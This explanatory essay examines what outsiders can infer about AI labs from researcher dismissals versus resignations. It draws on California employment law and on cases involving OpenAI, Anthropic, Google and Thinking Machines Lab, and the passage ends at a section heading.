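# What a dismissal reveals about an AI lab, compared with a voluntary resignation

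## What does an outsider know when a researcher leaves an AI lab?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also employ researchers to study how those systems could cause harm. When one of them leaves, journalists, regulators and other researchers often treat the departure as evidence about the company, because they can see little else of what happens inside it. How much they can learn depends a good deal on whether the researcher resigned or was dismissed, and two departures in the autumn of 2026 show the difference.

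On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on X that he was resigning (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He gave the reasons himself, writing that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

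On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had leaked to the press or engaged in any foul play in their dealings with an outside auditor, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

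### Dismissal, resignation and layoff

In a voluntary resignation, the employee chooses to leave without being told to. In a dismissal, or firing, the employer decides, because of something about the individual, such as a breach of policy, poor work, or a loss of trust. A layoff is also the employer's decision, but the cause is a lack of work, so it implies nothing about the conduct of the people laid off.

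Official bodies classify departures slightly differently. In its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employees who left voluntarily as quits. It combines layoffs and discharges into one group, which includes firings for cause, plant closings and the end of seasonal work, so the group's total doesn't show how many people American employers fire. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) separates quits, layoffs and discharges because a claim for unemployment benefits depends partly on which one occurred. Officials who follow EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* decide whether someone left voluntarily by identifying the "moving party", the person who started the chain of events that ended the job.

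The words a company chooses can be an unreliable guide to how a researcher left. OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with the three researchers, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That phrase could also describe a resignation or a layoff, but OpenAI removed the doubt by adding in the same sentence that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

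Both labs have their headquarters in San Francisco. California, like nearly every American state, defaults to at-will employment, which means either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is legal. The rule is in the state's Labor Code (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024) and covers any job without a fixed term unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. An abrupt, unexplained firing is therefore lawful by default, and an outsider should not take the abruptness alone as a sign that the company has something to hide.

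The exception for illegal reasons matters, though. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, advice for employers from the California Chamber of Commerce, warns that relying on at-will status alone does not protect a company against most claims of wrongful termination or retaliation. A careful employer who expects a dispute will therefore want a lawful reason on file, but it may not be the reason the managers acted on.

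### One firing with three possible explanations

Suppose Dana, a researcher at an AI lab, sends her managers a memo in March warning that the team skipped a required safety test. In April the security staff discover that she copied an internal document to her own laptop, which the lab's rules forbid. In May the lab fires her and gives the copying as the reason. Everyone, including Dana, agrees on these facts.

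The stated reason may be the real one. Perhaps the managers would have fired anyone who copied that document, and the memo played no part in their decision.

Another possibility is that the memo angered the managers, and that they asked security to search Dana's files for something to use against her, after letting two of her colleagues off with a warning for the same breach. In that case, the dismissal is retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern or reporting a suspected violation. The laptop is a pretext, a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one. Dana did copy the document, but a true fact about an employee is still a pretext if it isn't why the managers dismissed her.

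A dismissal can also have what lawyers call mixed motives, where a legitimate reason and an improper one both played a part. This may be common. The managers could have been both worried about the laptop and tired of Dana's memos, and considered both when they met to discuss her. An outsider would then want to know whether they would have fired her if she had never written the memo, but the managers themselves may not know.

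An outsider who knows only the dates and the breach cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because they all produce the same sequence of events and the same press statement. It would help to know who asked for the search of Dana's files, whether that was before or after the memo, and what the lab did to other people who copied documents. The answers are in the lab's email and personnel records, which Dana can no longer see.

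### Who can see what

In real departures, the parties' knowledge differs in much the same way. The table shows what each party can normally see, though a lawsuit or a leak can change that.

| | After a resignation | After a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | What the researcher told them on leaving, and any complaints on file | Their own reasons, the investigation, and how they handled earlier cases |
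| The person who left | Their own reasons | What they did, what concerns they raised, and what managers told them at the end; not the discussion beforehand |
| Colleagues | The person's views over months of working together, and perhaps a farewell message | A sudden absence, an internal announcement, rumours; also how people at the lab normally behave |
| Outsiders | The public explanation, and whatever reporters can confirm | A short company statement, the fired person's account, and leaks |

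"Managers" is a simplification, because in a large company one person may run the investigation, another approve the firing and a third deliver the news, and each may know only part of the reason.

A fired researcher's colleagues rarely see the investigation, but they know how people at the lab ordinarily handle documents and talk to outside groups, so they can judge whether the researcher did something unusual or something half the team does every week. They also hear a lot of gossip. Forlini reported that Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote their letter partly in answer to "various versions of events circulating" among OpenAI staff. A current employee who speaks to a journalist may be repeating one of those versions rather than describing something they witnessed.

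### Who made the decision, and who talks about it

A resignation is the employee's decision, so the employee can explain the reasons publicly and say which reasons did not apply. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was troubled by where the pressure to race would lead. He may have kept other motives to himself or misjudged his own, but a reporter could still ask him directly why he left.

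A reporter has more trouble learning why a researcher left after a dismissal than after a resignation. The managers know why they acted but usually will not discuss it. The fired researcher speaks most freely but did not make the decision and may never have heard the full reason. Korbak, one of three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, said the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He got no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and did not link the firings to their communication with METR. An outsider therefore has a secondhand, one-line reason and a general charge, and cannot tell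 whether they describe the same conduct.

California law does little to help an outsider learn why a researcher left. An employer must give written notice to a worker it discharges or lays off, according to CalChamber's *Termination Notice and Unemployment Insurance*, but the notice is meant for the unemployment system. It identifies the company, the worker and the kind of change in employment, and the employer need not state the reason. The law requires no notice for a resignation.

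A fired researcher knows first-hand what they did, which concerns they raised and when, and what a manager told them in the final meeting, though they may misremember or leave out something embarrassing. They can only infer why the managers decided as they did, however confident they sound. Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He could well be right, but he is inferring other people's motives, so his claim should be weighed differently from Korbak's report of what someone told him directly.

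The company's denials have the opposite weakness. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. People at OpenAI do know whether that is true. They would also have every interest in saying it if it were false, and a company that had fired three people in retaliation would very probably have put out a similar sentence. So the party with the knowledge has a strong motive to shade it, and the party who is willing to talk lacks the knowledge. (The fired researchers have their own motives for shading, of course, starting with their reputations.)

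### Why this person, and what kind of lab

Arguments about a firing tend to confuse why the managers fired this particular person with how the lab treats people who raise safety concerns. A lab that usually treats such people well may still fire one for raising a concern, and a lab that treats them badly may fire one for an unrelated reason.

Suppose Dana's managers really would have fired anyone over the laptop, but have also spent two years moving critics off important projects. Her dismissal would be justified, even though the lab punishes dissent. At another lab, dozens of researchers might object to release plans every month without being punished, until one manager with a grudge builds a false case against one of them. That firing would be unjust, but it wouldn't be typical of the lab.

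American employment law has had to separate these questions because employees bring both kinds of claim. In *Cooper v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which Black employees at the bank's branch in Charlotte, North Carolina, alleged racial discrimination. The trial judge found a pattern of discrimination in two pay grades but no proof of one in higher grades. But he also found that the bank had discriminated against two individual employees, both of whom worked in those higher grades. An appeals court reversed both the pattern finding and the individual findings on the evidence, and held that its ruling on the pattern barred other employees from suing over their own treatment.

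The Supreme Court reversed that last step. In the opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Stevens wrote that an individual's claim concerns "the reason for a particular employment decision", while a claim against the employer's general practice concerns a pattern of decisions. He saw no conflict between the trial judge's two conclusions. A court can find no general pattern and still leave open the possibility that the employer wronged a particular person.

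Stevens acknowledged that the two questions are related, since the finding of no general pattern would be relevant to whether the bank's stated reason in a single case was a pretext. Similarly, an outsider who knows that a lab has pushed out several critics has reason to be more suspicious of its next firing. Inferring a pattern from a single case is less reliable. The appeals court had not considered two or three instances of discrimination enough to establish a general policy, and Stevens approved of its caution. A newspaper reader carries no legal burden of proof and can reasonably form a weak opinion on less evidence than a court would need. But a few cases are still limited evidence of a pattern, especially if they are not independent. OpenAI's three dismissals came out of one investigation, by the company's own account, so they are closer to one instance than to three.

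The two questions also need different evidence. An outsider would need Dana's file and the managers' messages to learn why the lab fired her. Learning how the lab treats dissent requires cases that never made the news, including researchers who complained and were then promoted, ignored or moved to duller projects. A range of current and former staff could tell an outsider a fair amount about how the lab treats dissent but nothing about why it fired Dana.

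A firing can also change how a lab treats safety concerns, whatever the true reason for it, because colleagues react to what they think happened. In their letter, the three researchers claim that terminations as abrupt as theirs are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that current employees are afraid to speak up. The three no longer work at OpenAI and are in dispute with it, so their claim is weak evidence of how many employees feel this way. But firings could plausibly have this effect even if OpenAI fired no one unfairly. If managers dismiss a safety researcher for a good reason and don't disclose it, colleagues have to guess, and some of them will guess that the memo was the reason.

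## When is it unclear whether someone was fired or resigned?

Employers and employees sometimes disagree about whether a departure was a firing or a resignation, and an outsider who uses either word takes a side. Nobody disputes that Coxon resigned from Anthropic or that OpenAI fired its three safety researchers, but Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 is a well-documented example of such a disagreement.

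### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. In autumn 2020, she and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the risks of large language models. They discussed the energy that training consumes, the racist and sexist text in the training data, and how easily fluent machine-written text can fool people, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

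About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes the days that followed. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults, but told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia emailed to ask for confirmation that Gebru had done as instructed.

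The next day Gebru sent two emails, which are easy to confuse. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. In the other, to an internal mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies, she told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them, and accused the company of silencing marginalised people. This second email, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full, contains nothing about resigning.

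On Wednesday evening one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. In the text that Gebru quoted and Business Insider printed, Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to the conditions, respected Gebru's decision to leave as a result, and was accepting her resignation. But she also wrote that the resignation was "effective today", sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

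Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote, explaining that she had asked for conditions first and said she would respond after her vacation. In later tweets, she said that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired, according to KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits after controversy*.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff the company's version on Thursday. He wrote that Gebru had said that if Google did not meet her demands, "she would leave Google and work on an end date", and added, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Dean did not mention that Google had brought the date forward, or why. He criticised the mailing-list email but did not give it as a reason her job had ended that day. Someone who read only his message would have thought that Gebru resigned because Google refused her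 demands.

Google and Gebru describe her exit differently but agree on much of what happened. Gebru said she would leave at some later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her job immediately, citing a different email as the reason for the haste. Neither "resigned" nor "fired" conveys both that Gebru raised the possibility of leaving and that Google decided the date. Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation, which gives some support to Google's claim that she resigned, but Kacholia's decision not to wait for that negotiation supports Gebru's claim that she was fired.

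The exact wording of Gebru's email to Kacholia would help most. Platformer did not publish it, and public accounts rely on Dean's paraphrase, Gebru's tweets and Simonite's summary. Google's claim that she resigned is more defensible if she wrote that she was resigning unless Google met her terms than if she wrote that they could discuss an end date if Google refused.

### What came out afterwards

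A week after the exit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised in a company-wide memo for the doubts the episode had caused among staff and promised a review, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). He called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation, writing that a talented leader had "left Google unhappily" (NDTV, 2020).

Google finished the review in February 2021 but declined to say what it had found (Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021)). Dean told staff that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". Human resources staff would now review sensitive exits, Google would clarify how it approves research papers, and vice presidents' pay would depend partly on diversity goals. Gebru replied that Google was adopting some of the changes she had presumably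 lost her job for requesting.

The apology and new rules are good evidence that Google's leaders thought the exit had gone badly, but they don't help much in determining who ended the job, because Google might have responded the same way after clumsily accepting a real resignation. Google still called the exit a resignation when Simonite's article appeared that June.

Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Reviewers for an academic conference on fairness in computing accepted it anyway, and it appeared in the 2021 proceedings. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's objection therefore looks like a weak reason for withdrawing the paper, but that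 doesn't settle whether Gebru resigned. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper or why Gebru's resistance led to such a quick exit.

Agreeing on whether the departure was a firing or a resignation would not have settled the reasons for it. On the day Dean announced the end of the review, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of the Ethical AI team, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Google and Mitchell both called this a firing, but her lawyers linked it to her complaints about race and gender equity.

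### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines Lab

Barret Zoph's exit from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 is a useful example because accounts from both his old and new employers became public within days, which rarely happens. His exit was not a dispute about AI safety.

Zoph was the company's chief technology officer and had co-founded it with Mira Murati, who previously held the same role at OpenAI. On 14 January Murati posted on X that the company had "parted ways" with him. An hour later Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, according to The Information.

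Murati was blunter with her own staff, telling them she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The technology journalist Kylie Robison first reported the claim in a post, citing two sources (Gairola (2026), in *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati*).

Simo gave OpenAI's staff a different account in a memo, which *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes from Bloomberg's reporting. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that "he was considering leaving and she fired him today". She acknowledged the allegation of unethical conduct and added, "We do not share these concerns." On X, she said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks.

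Zoph told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He also said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and called any suggestion otherwise false and defamatory. The *Journal*'s sources, as summarised in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, said Murati had worried for months about Zoph's productivity, after learning of his relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. Two days before the firing, he and two others had asked for more decision-making power, and Murati had asked why he had not been doing his job.

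These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A source in Wired's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* said that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. That could be true even if he had told her on Monday that he might leave, since he may not have said where. Zoph's denial covers only what the company told him, and Murati could have had reasons that she gave to her staff and not to him. It would still be odd to announce a reason to the whole company without giving it to Zoph.

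Zoph and Simo both said that Murati fired Zoph, and according to reports from inside the company, Murati said so too. It is unclear whether he was already leaving when she dismissed him. She may have acted because of his conduct, because he was about to defect, or for both reasons. The commentator Siegler favoured a version of "you can't quit, you're fired!" but labelled it speculation, and no public evidence rules out the alternatives.

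Later events have not cleared this up. Zoph left OpenAI after five months, and *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026) reported the company's confirmation and his goodbye message but not whose decision it was. In August Google hired him as a research vice president, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Two large companies hired him after the allegation was public, which suggests that neither thought it disqualifying. But both badly wanted people with his skills, and their decisions are weak evidence of why Murati acted.

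Some later coverage also omitted the word "fired". Field wrote that Zoph had "departed the role abruptly" after reports of alleged misconduct, and IT之家 wrote that he had left suddenly after a disagreement with Murati. A reader who first saw the story in August could easily have taken the January exit for a resignation.

### Resignations that the law treats as dismissals

Two weeks after her exit, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) she had thought Google might make her "miserable enough to leave". If it had, she would have resigned, and the argument would have been about constructive discharge, a resignation that the law treats as a dismissal because the employer made conditions intolerable.

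In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the Supreme Court of California set out the state's test for when a resignation counts as a firing. The employee must show that conditions at the time of the resignation were so bad that a reasonable person in the same position would have felt compelled to leave. The employee must also show that the employer created those conditions on purpose or knew about them and let them continue; showing that managers should have known is not enough.

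Courts set a high standard for treating a resignation as a firing. Turner had reported what he believed was illegal conduct by co-workers, and later received a poor performance rating and resigned. The court ruled against him, reasoning that one bad review was not intolerable and that the conduct he reported had happened years earlier. Usually an employee needs to show a continuous pattern of mistreatment or something unusually severe. A single incident can be enough if it is extreme, such as an employer demanding that the employee commit a crime.

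Suppose Dana resigns after her managers move her to a dull project, leave her out of meetings and give her a mediocre review. She would probably lose a constructive discharge claim, although most people would say her managers pushed her out. If they had ordered her to falsify a safety report that the law required the lab to file, she would have a much better case. A researcher who has not been mistreated but leaves because the lab is building powerful systems too quickly has resigned voluntarily by any definition.

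If Dana won on this point, her resignation would count as a dismissal. But employers in California can generally dismiss people at will, so she would still have to prove that the dismissal was illegal, for instance because it was retaliation for her memo. Few outsiders will see that evidence tested. Unless a court rules otherwise, the lab can accurately say that she resigned.

### Negotiated exits and threats of dismissal

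A resignation can also hide an employer's decision to fire someone. Suppose Dana's managers tell her on a Monday that they will fire her on Friday over the laptop, but will give her three months' pay and a neutral reference if she resigns first. She accepts. The lab lowers its risk of a lawsuit and avoids a public row, and Dana can tell her next employer that she resigned. She posts a polite farewell, and her manager replies with thanks.

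Outsiders would then see only evidence of a voluntary resignation. California's unemployment officials would have good reason to call the departure a discharge, since the lab was the "moving party", meaning the side that initiated it. But they would need to hear about Monday's conversation, and they don't publish individual claims, so outsiders wouldn't see their decision.

Other negotiated exits have no single decision-maker. Dana may be tired of fighting and her managers tired of her memos, so they agree through lawyers on a departure date and a payment. There may be no good answer to who ended the job. Economists who study executive departures face the same difficulty, and often use rules of thumb, such as the executive's age and what the press reported, to separate forced exits from voluntary ones.

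An immediate departure, no new job, and silence from someone who is normally outspoken can suggest that a person was forced out, but none of these signs is reliable. A company may cut off a researcher's access on the day the researcher announces a move to a competitor, and plenty of people quit without another job because they are exhausted.

### What to check before using either word

Knowing who acted first helps, but the answer depends on where the story begins. Zoph moved first if his exit began with Monday's conversation about leaving, but Murati did if it began with her concerns the previous summer. Gebru emailed Kacholia before Google replied, but after Google had ordered the paper withdrawn. Timelines that start late deserve caution because they may leave out an earlier move by the other side.

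Written messages from the time are better evidence than later summaries, and the effective date and any conditions are the details to check. Kacholia's reply shows that Google chose the departure date, which Dean's message didn't reveal. A termination letter written before the press became interested could show whether the company gave Zoph a reason.

Each side also has a reason to prefer its own word. Google had an interest in saying "resigned" because a firing invites a legal claim and protest from colleagues. Thinking Machines had more reason to say "fired" because it had been in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and investors might worry less about an executive dismissed for misconduct than about a co-founder who had chosen a rival. OpenAI had reason to defend the man it had just hired.

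Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Gebru's clarification that nobody had explicitly fired her is an example, and it makes the rest of her account somewhat more credible. When the evidence still doesn't show whether someone was fired or resigned, a writer can describe the events instead. In Gebru's case, she said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment the next day.

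## Why does the company say so little, and what do its statements mean?

Even when everyone agrees that a company fired a researcher, the company often declines to say why, or releases a sentence or two that its lawyers have checked. Its reasons for saying little are mostly legal, and they apply whether or not the dismissal was fair.

### Why companies stay quiet

A private employer in California generally does not have to explain a firing to the public, and under at-will employment it does not have to give a reason even to the researcher. A company that explains a firing publicly usually does so by choice and takes on risks it could have avoided by saying nothing.

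One of these is a defamation suit. In California, libel is a false and unprivileged written publication that injures someone's reputation, and slander is the spoken version, according to the California Legislature's summary of existing law in *Assembly Bill No. 2770* (2018). A true statement is therefore neither, but if a lab told reporters that Dana stole documents and she sued, it might spend years proving that "stole" fairly described copying one file to a laptop.

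California law protects some of what employers say about former staff. Nolo's *California Reference Check Laws* describes a "qualified privilege" for references, under which a former employee cannot win a defamation suit if the employer was answering a prospective employer's request and acted without malice. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2015 California Code*, also requires credible evidence. In *Noel v. River Hills Wilsons*, also reproduced by Justia, a California court accepted that a former employer's reference was defamatory but ruled for the employer because the employee had no evidence from which a jury could infer malice.

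The protection for references does not cover what a company tells a reporter about why a researcher left, because the reporter is not a prospective employer. It also does not cover remarks about an applicant's constitutionally protected speech, which could matter if a lab's complaint about a researcher concerns something the researcher said. In 2018 the legislature added wording on sexual harassment. The privilege now includes communications about a harassment complaint between the employer and "interested persons", again only if made without malice, according to the text quoted in the Internet Defamation Blog's *Understanding the Common Interest Privilege*. This helps a company that wants to warn another employer about a harasser, but it does not generally protect what the company tells newspapers.

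Many employers say less about a former employee than the law allows. They tell prospective employers only the dates of employment, the job title and whether they would rehire the person, according to Work Lawyers' *Job References in California*. A former employee can claim triple damages if the employer gives a prospective employer false information, or volunteers information to stop the person from being hired.

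An employer can lose in court over the reason it gives for a firing, even if the firing was lawful and the employer never publicised the reason. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, discusses the case of Michael Tilkey, whom the insurer Allstate fired. Allstate recorded its reason on a form that securities firms file when a licensed employee leaves. Prospective employers in the same line of work could see the form, so Tilkey had little choice but to disclose the reason when they asked about past terminations. A jury found that Allstate had defamed him. An appeals court upheld that finding, although it overturned the verdict that the firing itself was unlawful.

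Employees also have a right to privacy. California's constitution lists privacy as an inalienable right, and the state Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that private organisations, as well as the government, can violate it. A personnel file may contain medical information, performance reviews and colleagues' remarks. A fired researcher who wants the facts made public can consent to the release of their own records, and if the company still refuses, the researcher's privacy no longer explains the refusal.

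The company may still have reason to say little in order to protect other people's privacy. California's civil rights regulations require employers to have a process that keeps complaints of discrimination and harassment confidential as far as possible. In a team of ten, the date and subject of a complaint may be enough to identify the person who made it. If colleagues saw the company expose a complainant or a witness, they would have good reason not to report the next problem.

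The company's lawyers also worry about inconsistent explanations. Suppose Dana's lab tells reporters in May that it fired her over the copied document, then argues in court a year later that her work was poor. Her lawyer will compare the two explanations, and courts can treat a changed reason as evidence of pretext. If the lab had said nothing in May, her lawyer would have one fewer statement to use.

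A lawyer would advise the lab to stay silent whether it fired Dana over the laptop or the memo, because silence protects it either way. An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from "we do not comment on personnel matters".

### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

OpenAI commented briefly on its dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people could use the company's products. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she took a leave of absence, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firing in February.

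The company told her the firing was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She told the *Journal* the allegation was "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, Beiermeister opposed a plan that became known as "adult mode", which would let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that it could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that anonymous sources described these objections to the *Journal*. OpenAI praised her work and said that her "departure was not related to any issue she raised" as an employee.

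Landymore also noted that Beiermeister had started a mentorship programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025 and invited readers to "read between the lines". He gave no evidence that the complaint against her concerned the programme.

OpenAI shelved adult mode within three months of firing her. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced in October 2025 that it would launch that December, and the company then delayed it to early 2026. In January, the month of the firing, OpenAI briefed its outside wellbeing advisers, who unanimously objected. The company had already told them it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

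By late March OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. Engineers had struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the explicit text, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. Some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

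These events suggest that Beiermeister's worries about the product were reasonable. They reveal much less about why OpenAI fired her, because someone who is right about a product can still be fired for misconduct. OpenAI still meant to launch the feature in January, so her managers may not have welcomed her opposition. But many other people objected too, and the reports on the plan's collapse do not describe anyone else losing a job over it. That is only slight evidence against the idea that opposing adult mode was enough to get someone fired, since OpenAI could not fire outside advisers in the same way, and a vice president in charge of usage rules could probably obstruct a launch more than most employees could.

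Beiermeister is now a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Its biography of her mentions her safety work at OpenAI but not how she left. In June she and Altman appeared in the firm's video series, in which people play a party game about hidden murderers, and joked about suspecting each other, according to a *Journal* article republished by To Vima. The firm evidently did not think the allegation disqualified her, but it may have known no more about the complaint than the newspapers did. There appears to be no public court finding or internal document that settles why she was dismissed.

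### Reading OpenAI's sentence closely

OpenAI's praise for Beiermeister's contributions is compatible with any reason for firing her. The word "departure" doesn't reveal the reason either, since it could also describe a resignation.

The denial has more content. On an ordinary reading, "not related" would be false if her opposition to adult mode had played even a small part in the decision, so OpenAI ruled out mixed motives as well as outright retaliation. The words "any issue" also cover her concerns about child safety. But in that sentence OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the firing, or say who made the decision or whether anyone investigated the complaint.

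It helps to find a company's exact words, because a reporter's paraphrase can change their meaning. TechSpot (2026) wrote that OpenAI had said the firing was unrelated to Beiermeister's views on adult mode. The quoted sentence does not mention adult mode, and it refers to issues she "raised", not views she held. She reportedly told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI may well count that as raising an issue, but an evasive company could use "raised" to mean only formal complaints.

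News reports also differ on who gave discrimination as the reason. TechSpot attributed it to the *Journal*'s sources, while Landymore attributed it to OpenAI. In June, the *Journal* itself wrote that OpenAI "said the dismissal was based on allegations of sexual discrimination". OpenAI may have confirmed this to the *Journal* separately, but the sentence the press quoted in February does not include that reason. Someone who read only the June article would assume that the company had publicly accused her.

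Beiermeister denied having discriminated against anyone. In the words quoted, she did not deny that a colleague had complained, or accuse OpenAI of firing her over adult mode. Her statement and OpenAI's could therefore both be true. A colleague might have complained sincerely, and managers might have believed him and fired her for it, even though she had done nothing wrong. The complaint could also have been accurate, or a pretext. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the colleague alleged, what any investigation found, and whether the managers would have acted on the same complaint against an executive who supported adult mode.

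### Firing someone for how they raised a concern

A company that says it did not fire someone for raising a concern may still have fired them for how they raised it. Suppose Dana sent her memo to the whole company instead of to her managers, called her boss a liar in it, and attached a confidential test report. The lab fires her and announces that it welcomes safety concerns and did not dismiss her for having one. Its managers may believe this, because in their view they fired her for the insult and the attachment, though Dana will probably say they fired her for the memo.

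The lab has a fair point if it would also have fired someone who attached the same report to a complaint unrelated to safety. Researchers with good intentions can still expose a customer's data or reveal how to bypass a safeguard. But the distinction between the content of a concern and how someone raised it is easy to abuse. Managers who ignore every concern raised through the approved channel, and punish people who use any other, can truthfully say they never fired anyone for the content of a concern. Outsiders should ask whether the approved channel worked, and whether the lab punished the same conduct when no safety concern was involved.

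In Google's reply to Gebru, for example, Kacholia objected to how Gebru had behaved as a manager in sending the mailing-list email, but that behaviour consisted of making a criticism. In October 2026, OpenAI called the conduct of its three safety researchers a "breach of trust", CBS News reported. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Nothing in the reporting on Beiermeister suggests that OpenAI objected to how she raised her concerns.

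Denials differ in how much they exclude. Here are four that Dana's lab might issue:

| The lab's statement | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| "We value Dana's work and encourage debate." | The managers fired her for the memo. |
| "We did not fire Dana for raising safety concerns." | They fired her for how she raised them, or her concerns were one reason among several. |
| "Dana's concerns, and how she raised them, played no part in our decision." | Someone angry about the memo started the investigation, and the managers who fired her did not know. |
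| "Security found the copied file during a routine check on 3 April, before anyone there had seen the memo." | The lab usually lets people off with a warning for this. |

The last statement is the most useful because it contains facts that someone could check. A lab would be taking a risk by inventing the date of a security check, since the logs might come out in a lawsuit. Falsely issuing a general denial of motive is less risky, because an outsider can rarely prove what a manager was thinking.

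### When the reason comes from anonymous sources

When a company will not say on the record why it fired someone, the reason often reaches the public anyway through unnamed sources. Some are executives who speak anonymously with the company's approval, which is known as a background briefing. Others are colleagues of the person who complained, or friends of the person who was fired. Reporters may describe them all as "people familiar with the matter", so readers cannot tell whether they are hearing the company's position or office gossip.

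A company can gain a lot when an unnamed source gives the press the damaging reason for a firing. Its official statement can stay short and polite, and it can later disown the source's version if that turns out to be wrong. The fired person may want to sue for defamation but not know who the source is. California's shield law makes that person harder to identify, because a judge generally cannot hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source.

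Leaks don't always favour the company, though. Anonymous sources also told the *Journal* about Beiermeister's objections to adult mode. No one outside OpenAI knows whether it approved any of the leaks about her, so we can't assume that the company planted the unflattering ones and her friends supplied the rest.

Someone accused anonymously will struggle to answer. The account may not include a date, a remark or the name of the person who complained, so the accused can only deny all of it, as a guilty person would too. A more detailed reply is also risky. Suppose an unnamed source tells a reporter that Dana bullied a junior colleague. If Dana describes the argument she thinks the source means, she may identify the colleague, appear to be attacking someone who complained about her, and reveal an incident the public had not heard of. She may also guess the wrong incident. Her emails might have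 helped her respond, but the lab has them.

### Evidence the company cannot publish

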